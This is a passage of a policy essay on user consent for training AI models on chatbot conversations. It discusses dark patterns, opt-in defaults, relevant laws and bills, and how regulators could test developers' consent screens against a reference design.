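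Chwang also proposes that a person's consent is free of framing effects if she would still have agreed had the same information been presented differently. The 20% pass this test for the two sets of labels in the example, and other people being easier to sway does not make their consent doubtful. Some of the 20% might still refuse under a third set of labels, so the developer cannot be sure that all of them would pass a broader test.

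The comparison must not extend to every lawful design, though. If it included screens that make agreeing laborious, such as the German cookie notice with empty boxes, hardly anyone's consent would count as valid. Unlike framing, which changes only how an option is described, extra clicks change how much effort it takes.

Chwang suggests removing a framing effect by explaining it to patients or by having them write down the advantages and disadvantages of each option, which eliminated the effect in one medical study. Director doubts that teaching people about their biases does much good. Few people would complete a written exercise like this before using a chatbot, so it would be more useful in a follow-up test with a sample of users.

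### No neutral screen

The developer could defend the Accept screen by pointing out that every screen influences people. One button has to come before the other, and someone has to choose the wording of the labels. Chwang makes the same point about medicine. A doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate still has to say one of them first, and one colour in a pie chart may catch the eye more than another. If influence alone invalidated consent, nobody could validly consent to surgery either.

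This defends the users' consent well but the developer's choice poorly. Director discusses a case adapted from the philosopher Robert Noggle, in which Jones is travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes, which he could have avoided. Similarly, the developer has to put some words on its buttons, but it does not have to pick the words that make the most objectors agree.

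Companies have often used this freedom to encourage people to consent. Utz and colleagues examined 1,000 cookie notices from popular EU websites in August 2018 and found that 57.4% steered visitors towards accepting. Only 3.2% showed a simple choice between accepting and declining. Regulators have since taken action against some of these designs, but companies still choose most of what the screen shows.

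Premise 3 describes current practice, which a law could change. Suppose a regulator tested both screens and required every developer to use the Accept screen because people found it easier to read. Half of users would still agree, and the answers of the 30% would still depend on the design, but the developer would no longer have chosen the design. Premise 4 would then give no reason to reject their consent.

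The designer's choice affects how fairly the developer can rely on the user's answer, even though she sees the same words, presses the same button, and has the same understanding and freedom either way. A shopkeeper who knows that a customer has misread the price has less right to insist on the sale than one who doesn't. Similarly, a developer that chose the Accept screen because it gained 30 points in a test knows that most of the people who agreed would have refused if asked more explicitly.

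Neither the developer nor a regulator can tell which users clicked "Accept" because of the screen's design, since every click looks the same. A regulator therefore has to accept or reject the screen for everyone.

Rejecting the Accept screen would also cancel the consent of the 20% who would have agreed anyway. The developer could regain their consent by asking again with the explicit screen. If the regulator wrongly accepts the screen, the developer may train on the chats of people who objected, and it cannot easily remove their influence from a finished model. The second problem is harder to fix, which is a reason to reject a doubtful screen before training starts.

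### Ballot order

Design also influences elections to some extent. Candidates listed first on a ballot tend to gain a few extra votes, yet officials count every vote, including those that would have gone to someone else if the names had been in a different order. Some places, including Ohio and Tasmania, rotate the names so that each candidate comes first on a similar share of ballots.

Suppose that 4% of voters choose whichever of two candidates is listed first, while 49% firmly prefer Brown and 47% firmly prefer Adams. If Adams is first on every ballot, he wins by 51% to 49%. If officials rotate the names, each candidate gets half of the 4%, and Brown wins by 51% to 49%. Rotation corrects the result without officials deciding that anyone's vote was invalid.

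This is a helpful reply to premise 4, because it shows that an institution can accept individual choices and still correct for the influence of design. But rotation balances one person's vote against another's, and one user's refusal does not take another user's chats out of the training set. If the developer showed each screen to half of its users, 35% would agree overall. That figure would include 15% who happened to see the Accept screen and would have refused on the other one.

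Rotating the screens would stop the developer from choosing the more profitable one for everyone, but the answers of 30% of users would still depend on chance. An election also has to produce a winner, while a developer that is unsure whether someone agreed can leave her data out of training.

### Solove's case for limits on use

Solove agrees with much of the sceptical argument but thinks consent has more basic problems than screen design. To weigh the risks of sharing data, a person would have to understand the company's security, its contracts with other firms and what its algorithms might infer. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and still cannot say with confidence whether to use a smart doorbell. Thousands of organisations also want people's data, so nobody could examine each request properly even if the screens were perfect.

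Solove (2013), *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, adds that it makes more sense to assess the costs and benefits of data use cumulatively than person by person. This fits AI training well, because one chat contributes almost nothing to a model. A user who considers only her own chat has little reason to think about what a developer can build from millions of them.

For Solove, then, neither the 20% nor the 50% would show much meaningful agreement. *Murky Consent* argues that opt-in can make matters worse, because a company with a recorded yes feels entitled to do more with the data. A company that relies on people's failure to opt out knows its permission is doubtful and may be more careful.

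Solove nevertheless rejects abolishing consent. Officials would have to decide almost every use of personal data, and some people are happy to trade their data for a discount. The article instead proposes "murky consent", a weak permission that regulators could declare invalid if the company broke any of four duties:

- to ask in an appropriate way, with stricter methods for riskier uses and no trickery;
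- to respect people's reasonable expectations about their data;
- to put people's interests before its own;
- to avoid unreasonable risks to individuals and society.

AI training is one of Solove's examples. A company can add a sentence about it to a privacy notice or show a message that people must accept, and many people would agree under either opt-out or opt-in. If they could not reasonably have expected the training, Solove would treat neither method as enough. The choice between the two screens would then matter less, because even the developer with a 50% consent rate would get only a narrow permission. Solove compares this approach to the regulation of medicines and cars, where the authorities keep the most dangerous products off the market and people choose among the rest.

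Such limits could protect the 30% better than another change of label. However, the duty to respect reasonable expectations could weaken, since people will come to expect training once most chatbot companies do it. Solove also wants companies to remain unsure whether the permission they have obtained will hold, so that they act cautiously. This suits uses that a company can stop at once, such as targeted advertising, but a developer cannot easily undo training, so it might train first and argue about the permission afterwards.

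Solove gives no measurements showing that opt-in makes companies bolder. He also acknowledges in *Murky Consent* that some laws already contain some of the four duties. Under the GDPR, for instance, a company that has obtained consent must still treat people fairly and keep their data secure.

### Letting the law choose the design

Utz and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their experiments. They want the law to specify how companies must obtain consent, not just require it. For cookies, they recommend opt-in notices that let people choose between categories of purposes. Such rules would take away much of the freedom that premise 3 depends on.

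Their proposal is not neutral either. They expect that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if websites followed the GDPR's principles, and conclude that advertisers should look for other ways to make money. If a regulator imposed such a screen for AI training, a developer could fairly object that the regulator had settled the outcome in advance and then called it the users' choice. Unlike the developer, the regulator does not profit from the answer, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. But it would still need to justify its choice of screen by something better than the consent rate it preferred, such as whether people understood the question and later stood by their answers.

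Solove expects stricter consent rules to produce more requests and more fatigue, until people click yes just to make the requests disappear. This objection is serious for cookie notices but weaker for chatbots, because most people use only a few and each developer could ask once. It would be stronger if every app with an AI feature began asking too.

### People who never answer

People can support opt-in without believing that everyone who says yes has thought about it, because its clearest benefit goes to people who give no answer. A 2021 New York Times editorial, which Solove quotes, argued that opt-in would help curb the excesses of large technology companies, and King and colleagues recommend it for AI training.

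The example has so far assumed that everyone answers. Suppose instead that the developer lets people close the screen, and only half of them choose a button. Of those who do, the same 20% and 50% agree.

| Share of all users whose chats the developer may use | Explicit screen | Accept screen |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in: silence keeps chats out | 10% | 25% |
| Opt-out: silence lets training go ahead | 60% | 75% |

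Changing the labels moves the result by 15 percentage points, while changing the default for people who don't answer moves it by 50. The default is also part of the design, but here it protects people whose wishes the developer does not know.

Many of those people may not realise they have a decision to make. Of the 49 respondents in the German cookie survey who had not clicked on the notice, 20 said they had not noticed it and 11 did not know what would happen if they clicked. Some assumed the site would set no cookies unless they made a choice. Opt-in would give these people the result they expected.

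Opt-in leaves out people who would gladly contribute but never get round to answering, and it does not protect people who click "Accept" without understanding the question. Solove considers opt-in far superior to opt-out but still inadequate, largely because people can agree without understanding. A law could meet part of this objection by requiring opt-in and also limiting what a developer may do with the data of those who agree.

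The sceptic's conclusion does not follow even if consent was invalid for all of the 30% whose answer depends on the screen. When everyone answers, a consent requirement still excludes the chats of the half who refuse on both screens and allows the use of chats from the 20% who agree on both. When some people don't answer, it excludes their chats too. Design determines the answers of the remaining 30%, so their protection depends on who chooses the screen and on what the developer may do after they click yes.

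## What a consent rule for AI training would have to specify

If a law required consent for AI training but let developers design the consent screen, they could choose the design that got the most people to agree. The law would therefore have to specify parts of the design. EU rules leave much of it open, including the button labels, but lawmakers have already written most of the provisions a stricter rule would need, often for other purposes.

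### Laws and bills to borrow from

California has the most detailed rules. The state privacy agency's regulations (CPPA, 2026) list designs that businesses may not use when asking for consent. The underlying statute defines consent much as the GDPR does. Under it, agreement obtained through dark patterns is not consent, as CPPA's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-02* (2024) points out. But California requires consent only for some uses, such as those that do not fit the context in which the business collected the data. All six developers in King and colleagues' study have to comply with California's law, and all trained on chats by default.

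India's Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, published in November 2025, focus on the notice companies must give when they ask for consent. The notice must be understandable on its own, itemize the data and the purposes, and link to a way of withdrawing consent. The rules gave companies until May 2027 to comply. Indian law has no general equivalent of legitimate interest, so companies there will depend on consent more than companies in Europe do. The law also exempts data that people have made public themselves, which removes many social media posts from its scope.

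Two American bills deal with AI training directly. Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján introduced the AI CONSENT Act in March 2024. It would have required online platforms to get express, informed consent before training AI on people's data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would have enforced it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that use their data or copyrighted works without express prior consent. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will also lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

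In the EU, the Digital Omnibus contains new rules on how websites ask about cookies. The European Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would tackle deceptive design among other problems. Its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. Such a law could restrict misleading screens whichever legal basis a company relied on, but the plans describe problems to solve and do not set out what a consent screen should look like.

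| Text | Status | Does it require consent for AI training? | Main design rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's regulations | Current version in force since January 2026 | Only in some cases | Refusing must be as easy as agreeing; no bundling; silence is not consent |
| India's rules | Notice duties due to apply from May 2027 | Usually, except for data people have made public | Separate, itemised notice; withdrawal about as easy as agreeing |
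| AI CONSENT Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | Yes, for online platforms | Express, informed consent |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Sent to a Senate committee in 2025 | Yes | Express prior consent, which a company may not demand for data the service does not need |
| Digital Omnibus cookie rules | Under negotiation | No, they cover cookies | One-click refusal; a wait before asking again |

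### Silence and pre-selection

A ban on pre-selection keeps a company from counting people who did nothing as having consented. The GDPR already has such a ban, and California's version covers more situations. Under the CPPA's rules, someone who closes a pop-up or leaves the page has not consented. About half of the participants in the American cookie experiment believed the same.

Knodel and colleagues describe how users of X, formerly Twitter, noticed in 2024 that a pre-ticked box in their settings let the company train its chatbot Grok on their posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to the Irish High Court. The case ended when X agreed to suspend its use of the posts, so the court never ruled on whether the pre-ticked box was lawful.

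The ban does not bind a developer that relies on legitimate interest. A consent rule for training would close that gap for account holders, but the developer could still design the rest of the screen so that people click without thinking.

### Refusing as easily as agreeing

California's principle of "symmetry in choice" deals with screens that make refusal slow or hard to see. The path to the more private option may not be longer, harder or slower than the path to the less private one. CPPA gives several examples of screens that fail:

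- "Accept All" beside "More Information" or "Preferences", since refusing takes extra steps;
- "Yes" beside "Ask me later", since nobody can actually say no;
- a "Yes" button that is larger or more eye-catching than the "No" button.

The 2025 pop-up for Claude users would probably have failed too, because its "Accept" button was so prominent.

No opt-out can meet a strict symmetry rule, because agreeing by default takes no steps and refusing takes at least one. Brazilian users of Meta's services once needed eight steps to reach the form for refusing AI training, according to Knodel and colleagues. Cutting the eight steps to one would have helped a great deal, but refusing would still have taken more steps than agreeing. A law that required strict symmetry would therefore have to make developers ask users whether they agree to the training.

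California's "symmetry in choice" principle is mostly one-sided. It forbids making the private option harder to choose, while people who want to agree get weaker protection from a separate rule against unnecessary friction. This gap rarely matters, because developers have no reason to make agreeing difficult. The larger weakness is that the labels on two buttons of equal size can still steer people, and a regulator cannot measure that persuasion the way it can count clicks or measure buttons.

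### A separate question

When one button both accepts new terms and permits training, a click does not show which of the two the person wanted. The CPPA's regulations therefore do not accept agreement to general terms of use as consent, and India requires a standalone notice.

Knodel and colleagues recommend that messaging apps make a separate request for each AI feature. They also suggest that companies separate permission to use a feature from permission to train on what people do with it. Someone may want a chatbot to summarise a family conversation without wanting the summary in a training set.

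Asking for consent separately could leave an app with six AI features showing twelve questions, and people who face that many will stop reading them. A rule for training could avoid this by requiring one question per purpose instead of one per feature. A developer that wants to train general language models on data from all six features could list the six sources and ask once. People should then be able to exclude the more sensitive sources, such as voice recordings, in the settings.

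### Keeping unrelated features

A developer that may not hide the "No" button could still penalize people for pressing it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would invalidate consent that a company required for using its service if the data went beyond what the service reasonably needed. The CPPA gives the example of an app that finds cheap petrol nearby, which needs the user's location but may not make her agree to its sale to data brokers.

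The rule would have to define "unrelated", because a developer can make a feature depend on training, as Google did by joining chat history and training in one Gemini setting. A workable rule would treat a feature as unrelated unless the developer proved that it could not run without training on that person's data. Chat history would clearly count as unrelated, since ChatGPT provides it to people who refuse training.

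Even this test does not settle how much a company may charge or reward people.

### Prescribed wording

Labels had the largest effect of any lawful design feature in the French experiment, so a rule that lets developers choose the labels omits the most useful requirement. California forbids double negatives and considers switches marked only "on" or "off" confusing without further explanation. These rules exclude some bad wording but don't specify what a label should say. For example, "Improve the model for everyone" avoids double negatives but doesn't tell users that their personal data will be used for training.

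A regulator could write the question itself. For a chatbot, it might read:

> May we train our AI models on your chats? People who work for us may read some of them. A model may occasionally repeat something it was trained on. You can change your mind later, but we may not be able to remove your chats from models we have already trained.

The buttons would say "Train on my chats" and "Don't train on my chats", so a person who reads only the buttons would still know what she is deciding. The text would cover the facts most likely to change someone's answer.

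This wording is not neutral. A developer could complain that it mentions three drawbacks and no benefit. If the developer could show that training improves the product, it could reasonably ask for a sentence saying so. The regulator should also test whether people understand the text, since many parents in the KidsZone study failed the quiz even with the best design.

Fixed wording also goes out of date. A sentence about "chats" would not suit an AI system that watches the user's screen or listens in a meeting. Knodel and colleagues show how one vague term can make a short notice misleading. WhatsApp tells people who open its AI assistant that their "personal messages" stay private, but a message to the assistant may feel just as personal, and Meta can read it. The regulator would need to revise its text often or let developers depart from it under certain conditions.

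### Waiting before asking again

A consent rule would have to specify how soon a company may ask again after a refusal, because a person who refuses ten times and agrees once has, in practice, agreed. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal addresses this for cookies. It would let people refuse "with a single-click button or equivalent means" (quoted by Osborne Clarke) and make a website wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. The Council's text of October 2026 keeps one-click refusal but shortens the wait to four months (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

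Two months sounds like a small difference. But suppose someone who does not want to agree has a 10% chance of doing so by mistake each time she sees the question. The chance that she has agreed at least once after k requests is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

If someone who wants to refuse has a 10% chance of agreeing by mistake each time a website asks, the risk grows with the number of requests. With a four-month wait between requests, the website can ask six times in two years, and the chance that she agrees at least once is about 47%. With a six-month wait, it can ask four times, and the chance is about 34%. The 10% is invented, and real people may get better at refusing with practice or may grow tired. Either way, a waiting period makes mistakes accumulate more slowly but doesn't prevent them.

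The proposal also treats the two answers differently. After a refusal, the website may ask again once the waiting period is over. After a yes, the organisation may not ask again for as long as it can lawfully rely on that consent, according to a parallel provision for EU institutions in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). This spares people needless questions, but it means that consent may never expire, although refusals do. Knodel and colleagues instead recommend that companies ask people to renew their consent at reasonable intervals.

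AI training needs a stricter rule than cookies because one mistaken yes can put a year of chats into a model. A stricter rule is also easier to implement for AI training, because a chatbot developer can record a refusal in the person's account. A website often has to store a cookie to remember that someone refused cookies, a flaw that Taylor Wessing mentions. A refusal of AI training could therefore last until the person changes it or the developer wants the data for a substantially different purpose. A limit on repeat requests "for the same purpose" would need policing, since a developer could ask about training for coding in January and training for safety in February.

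### Withdrawing in the same place

The GDPR and India's rules both tie the ease of withdrawing consent to the ease of giving it, and the CPPA forbids unnecessary friction in either process. A rule for chatbots could be more concrete and require developers who ask for consent in the chat window to let users withdraw it there too.

People also need to know that their withdrawal worked. Since January 2026, California has required businesses to confirm opt-outs from the sale or sharing of data, including those a browser sends automatically, according to Inside Privacy's *California Finalizes Updates to Existing CCPA Regulations*. For training, a useful confirmation would give the date from which the developer stopped using the person's chats and say whether any models had already been trained on them. Knodel and colleagues want companies to make clear that opting out applies only to future training.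 Screen design cannot change that limit, so people need to be told about it when they agree as well as when they withdraw.

### Penalties that reach the model

A developer that can keep a model trained on data it collected without valid consent may treat a fine as the price of the data. California's regulations remove part of this advantage by placing a business that used dark patterns "in the position of never having obtained" consent. The business then has to justify everything it did with the data on some other ground.

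Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete trained models as well as personal data. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled people about their control over the app's face-recognition feature. King and colleagues count three companies that the FTC has ordered to delete both personal data and algorithms. As of 2025, the FTC had taken no such action against a large developer of language models.

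The threat of deletion is less believable against developers of leading models. Deleting such a model would destroy an enormous investment and disrupt many people's work, perhaps even if the violation was only a badly designed button, so a regulator with no other sanction may never use it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would instead let people sue for damages. A person who won could receive at least $1,000, so a million successful claims would cost the developer at least $1 billion. Lawsuits can reach companies that regulators ignore, but a person has to discover that a developer used her chats before she can sue.

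A graduated penalty would be easier to apply. The regulator could first order the developer to remove the affected chats from its training data and keep them out of later models. It could then set a date for withdrawing or retraining the model already trained on them, and reserve immediate deletion of a model for cases where the developer deliberately deceived users or the model reveals what people wrote. To enforce any of these steps, the regulator would need the developer to keep a record of which screen each user saw, how they answered, and which training runs used their data.

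### One choice for many services

Consent screens become tiresome if every app shows one, however well designed they are. Under Article 88b of the Commission's original plan for cookies, people would have set a preference once, and their browser would have sent it to every website in machine-readable form. Websites would have had to respect the signal, with an exception for media companies, and large browser makers would have had to offer it after four years. The Commission expected this to save businesses €820 million and the public sector €320 million, according to Euronews.

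The Council removed Article 88b from its text in June 2026, and KIberblick confirms that the signal is also missing from the October position. Google, which had asked for the deletion, called the signal a "proven-failed architecture", according to Heer's *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (2026). MLex's *Consent provision in EU 'digital omnibus' raises concerns, industry groups say* (2026) reports that fifteen European industry groups argued in February that central consent would create legal uncertainty, shift work to smaller companies, and weaken both the GDPR's consent standards and companies' direct relationships with users.

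Consumer groups wanted to keep the measure. BEUC (2026) called it one of the few in the package that would simplify things for consumers. Kill the Cookie Banner, a campaign by privacy organisations, says that up to 90% of people click yes although only around 3% want to be tracked. Like noyb's figures on Meta, this compares what people allow with what they want. The American cookie experiment is a stronger argument for the measure, because a single browser setting served users much better than any notice did.

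The industry groups are right about consent standards for agreement, but not for refusal. One click in a browser can hardly be specific and informed agreement to training by developers the person has never heard of. A refusal does not have to be specific or informed, so a person may refuse everyone, for any reason or none, without knowing who is asking. A signal for AI training could therefore carry a general refusal, while each developer would still have to ask for agreement separately.

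A browser signal that refuses AI training would need exceptions. Someone who refuses training in general may still want to help a university build a medical model. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied* (Rijo, 2026) describes a coalition that wants binding signals for each controller and each purpose, which would allow this. The law would also have to specify when a developer may ask for consent from someone whose browser signals refusal. If every developer could ask immediately, the signal would save users no trouble, so a sensible rule would make developers wait until the user opens the training settings.

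Similar tools already exist, but their legal force varies. Global Privacy Control adds a short message to a browser's requests, and California requires businesses to treat it as an opt-out from the sale or sharing of personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring such signals. From January 2027 another California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal. Germany adopted rules for consent-management services in 2025, but websites can choose whether to work with those services, as Freshfields' *How the EU Commission's Digital Omnibus could reshape cookie compliance in Europe* explains. India plans registered "consent managers", through which people can give, review and withdraw consent to many companies.

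Global Privacy Control currently does little to keep chatbot conversations out of AI training. A developer that trains its own model on its own users' chats is generally neither selling nor sharing them as California law defines those terms, so lawmakers would have to add training to what the signal covers. They would also have to decide whether the signal applies beyond the browser, because many people use chatbots in phone apps, where a browser setting has no effect. California already makes companies explain whether they apply a signal to the browser, the device or the whole account. Only applying it to the whole account would keep all of a person's chats out of training.

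Someone also has to choose the default for the browser's consent signal. If the default is to refuse, the signal becomes a form of delegated consent and is weak evidence of what individuals want. Google makes both Chrome and Gemini, so it would be designing the control that limits its own supply of data. A law could require the browser to ask users during installation, with neither option preselected.

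### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's tracking prompt is already close to a compulsory consent screen for a whole industry. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to show it before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Developers can add a sentence about their reasons, but Apple fixes the question and the two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". An app can show the prompt only once, and after that people can change their answer only in the phone's settings.

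Companies that measure app use have published very different consent rates. Flurry reported about 4% in the United States shortly after the prompt launched. A year later, AppsFlyer reported about 46% among people who had seen it. The firms covered different apps, periods and groups of users, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Both are far below the rates of 80% or more on many cookie notices. Still, AppsFlyer's figure shows that many people will agree to tracking on a plain screen written by someone other than the company asking.

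Apple's prompt also shows the risk of letting a company write the rules for its competitors. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate. The prompt did not give enough information for valid consent under European law, so app publishers had to ask again on their own screens. Users could refuse once but had to agree twice. Apple did not apply the same procedure to its own advertising. Italy's competition authority fined Apple another €98 million on similar grounds in December 2025.

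A public authority should issue the standard consent screen for AI training, and the same rules should apply to everyone, including companies that own a phone operating system or a browser. Using the screen should satisfy the legal requirement for consent, so that developers don't have to ask a second time. The rules should also cover anything shown just before the standard screen, because many apps precede Apple's tracking prompt with their own screen explaining why people should press "Allow".

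### Testing a developer's own screen

A regulator could publish a reference consent screen that any developer could use without further checks. A developer that preferred its own screen would first have to show, in a randomised test, that it did not produce many more agreements than the reference screen. Companies with too few users for a test would use the reference screen.

California already requires businesses to test their consent methods, but mainly to make sure that they work and do not undermine people's choices. It defines a dark pattern by the interface's effect, whatever the business intended. However, where a business did not intend the effect, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) emphasizes whether the business knew of the problem and failed to fix it. This gives companies some reason not to look for problems, and a compulsory test would remove that incentive.

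Suppose a chatbot developer shows the reference screen to 5,000 randomly chosen users and its own screen to another 5,000. All the figures are invented.

| | Reference screen | Developer's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Users who saw it | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Agreed | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Refused | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Closed it without answering | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Consent rate among all who saw it | 30% | 38% |

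The difference is eight percentage points. Some of it could be chance, so the regulator also needs the 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two consent rates as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The margin is about 1.9 points, so the real difference probably lies between 6.1 and 9.9 points.

The regulator has set a tolerance of five points in advance. If the whole range lies below five, the developer may use its screen. If the whole range lies above five, as it does here, the regulator reviews the screen. If the range includes five, the developer has to collect more data or use the reference screen.

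That last condition matters because a small test is imprecise. With 200 users in each group and the same consent rates, the range would be about −1 to 17 points. If the regulator could act only on a clear excess, the developer would pass by testing too few people. Requiring the developer to show that the excess is small gives it a reason to run a large test.

The five-point tolerance is a judgement. Going by the cookie experiments, a screen that changed only the order or colour of the buttons might pass, while most screens that hid the reject button would be sent for review or come close. A regulator might set a lower tolerance for the largest developers, because a five-point difference on a service with 100 million users is five million people.

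### What the consent rate cannot prove

The review should not assume that the developer's screen is deceptive. In the invented test, refusals rose as much as agreements and fewer people closed the screen, so the screen may just have been harder to ignore. The regulator could check whether people were misled by explaining the training to a sample of those who agreed and asking them again for consent.

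Suppose 10% of people who agreed on the reference screen change their minds, compared with 30% on the developer's screen. Then 27% of all users stand by their agreement after seeing the reference screen, and 26.6% after seeing the developer's, which suggests that most of the extra agreement on the developer's screen was mistaken. If instead 10% change their minds in both groups, the figures are 27% and 34.2%. The extra agreement then probably came from willing people who would not have agreed on the reference screen, and the regulator should consider improving that screen.

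The consent rate does not show whether consent is valid. Nearly everyone may agree and consent validly, as when volunteers for a research project have already decided to help. If a screen describes the training falsely and only 5% of users agree, their consent is still invalid, because they agreed to something that will not happen. Two screens can also have the same rate when most of those who agree on one understood the question and most of those who agree on the other did not.

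The comparison also depends on the reference screen, since a misleading one would make an equally misleading screen look acceptable. Regulators should therefore test their own text first to see whether people understand it and stand by their answers. They should publish the results so that developers and privacy groups can challenge them.

### How a developer could game the test

The rule has to require that agreement rates be calculated from everyone who saw the screen. Otherwise, the easiest way for a developer to hide a difference between screens is to leave out people who closed the screen without answering. In the invented test, exactly half of the people who answered agreed on each screen, so a developer that counted only them could report no difference.

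A developer could also test many versions and submit the one that passed. Suppose a screen really exceeds the reference by five points. It has about a 2.5% chance of passing a single test through luck. If the developer tries 20 such screens in separate tests, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

Requiring companies to register each test with the regulator before it starts would expose those that run several tests and report only the one they pass. A second test with new users would catch most of the screens that passed the first test by chance.

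Other methods affect both groups equally, so the comparison would miss them. A developer could tell all users for a month before the test that sharing chats helps to cure diseases, which might raise both consent rates. It could test only enthusiastic new subscribers, who agree to most requests, and then show the screen to everyone. It could also interrupt people during urgent work, when they will press whichever button dismisses the question fastest. Each of these could hide a difference between the groups that would appear under ordinary conditions.

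To prevent this, the regulator would have to control the wording, choose the test users at random from all accounts, decide when the question appears, and inspect the messages that users had recently received about training. It would also have to compare the consent rate after launch with the rate in the test. If 31% agreed in the test and 55% agree six months later on what is supposedly the same screen, something around the screen has probably changed, and the developer should have to explain the change before it trains on the extra chats.
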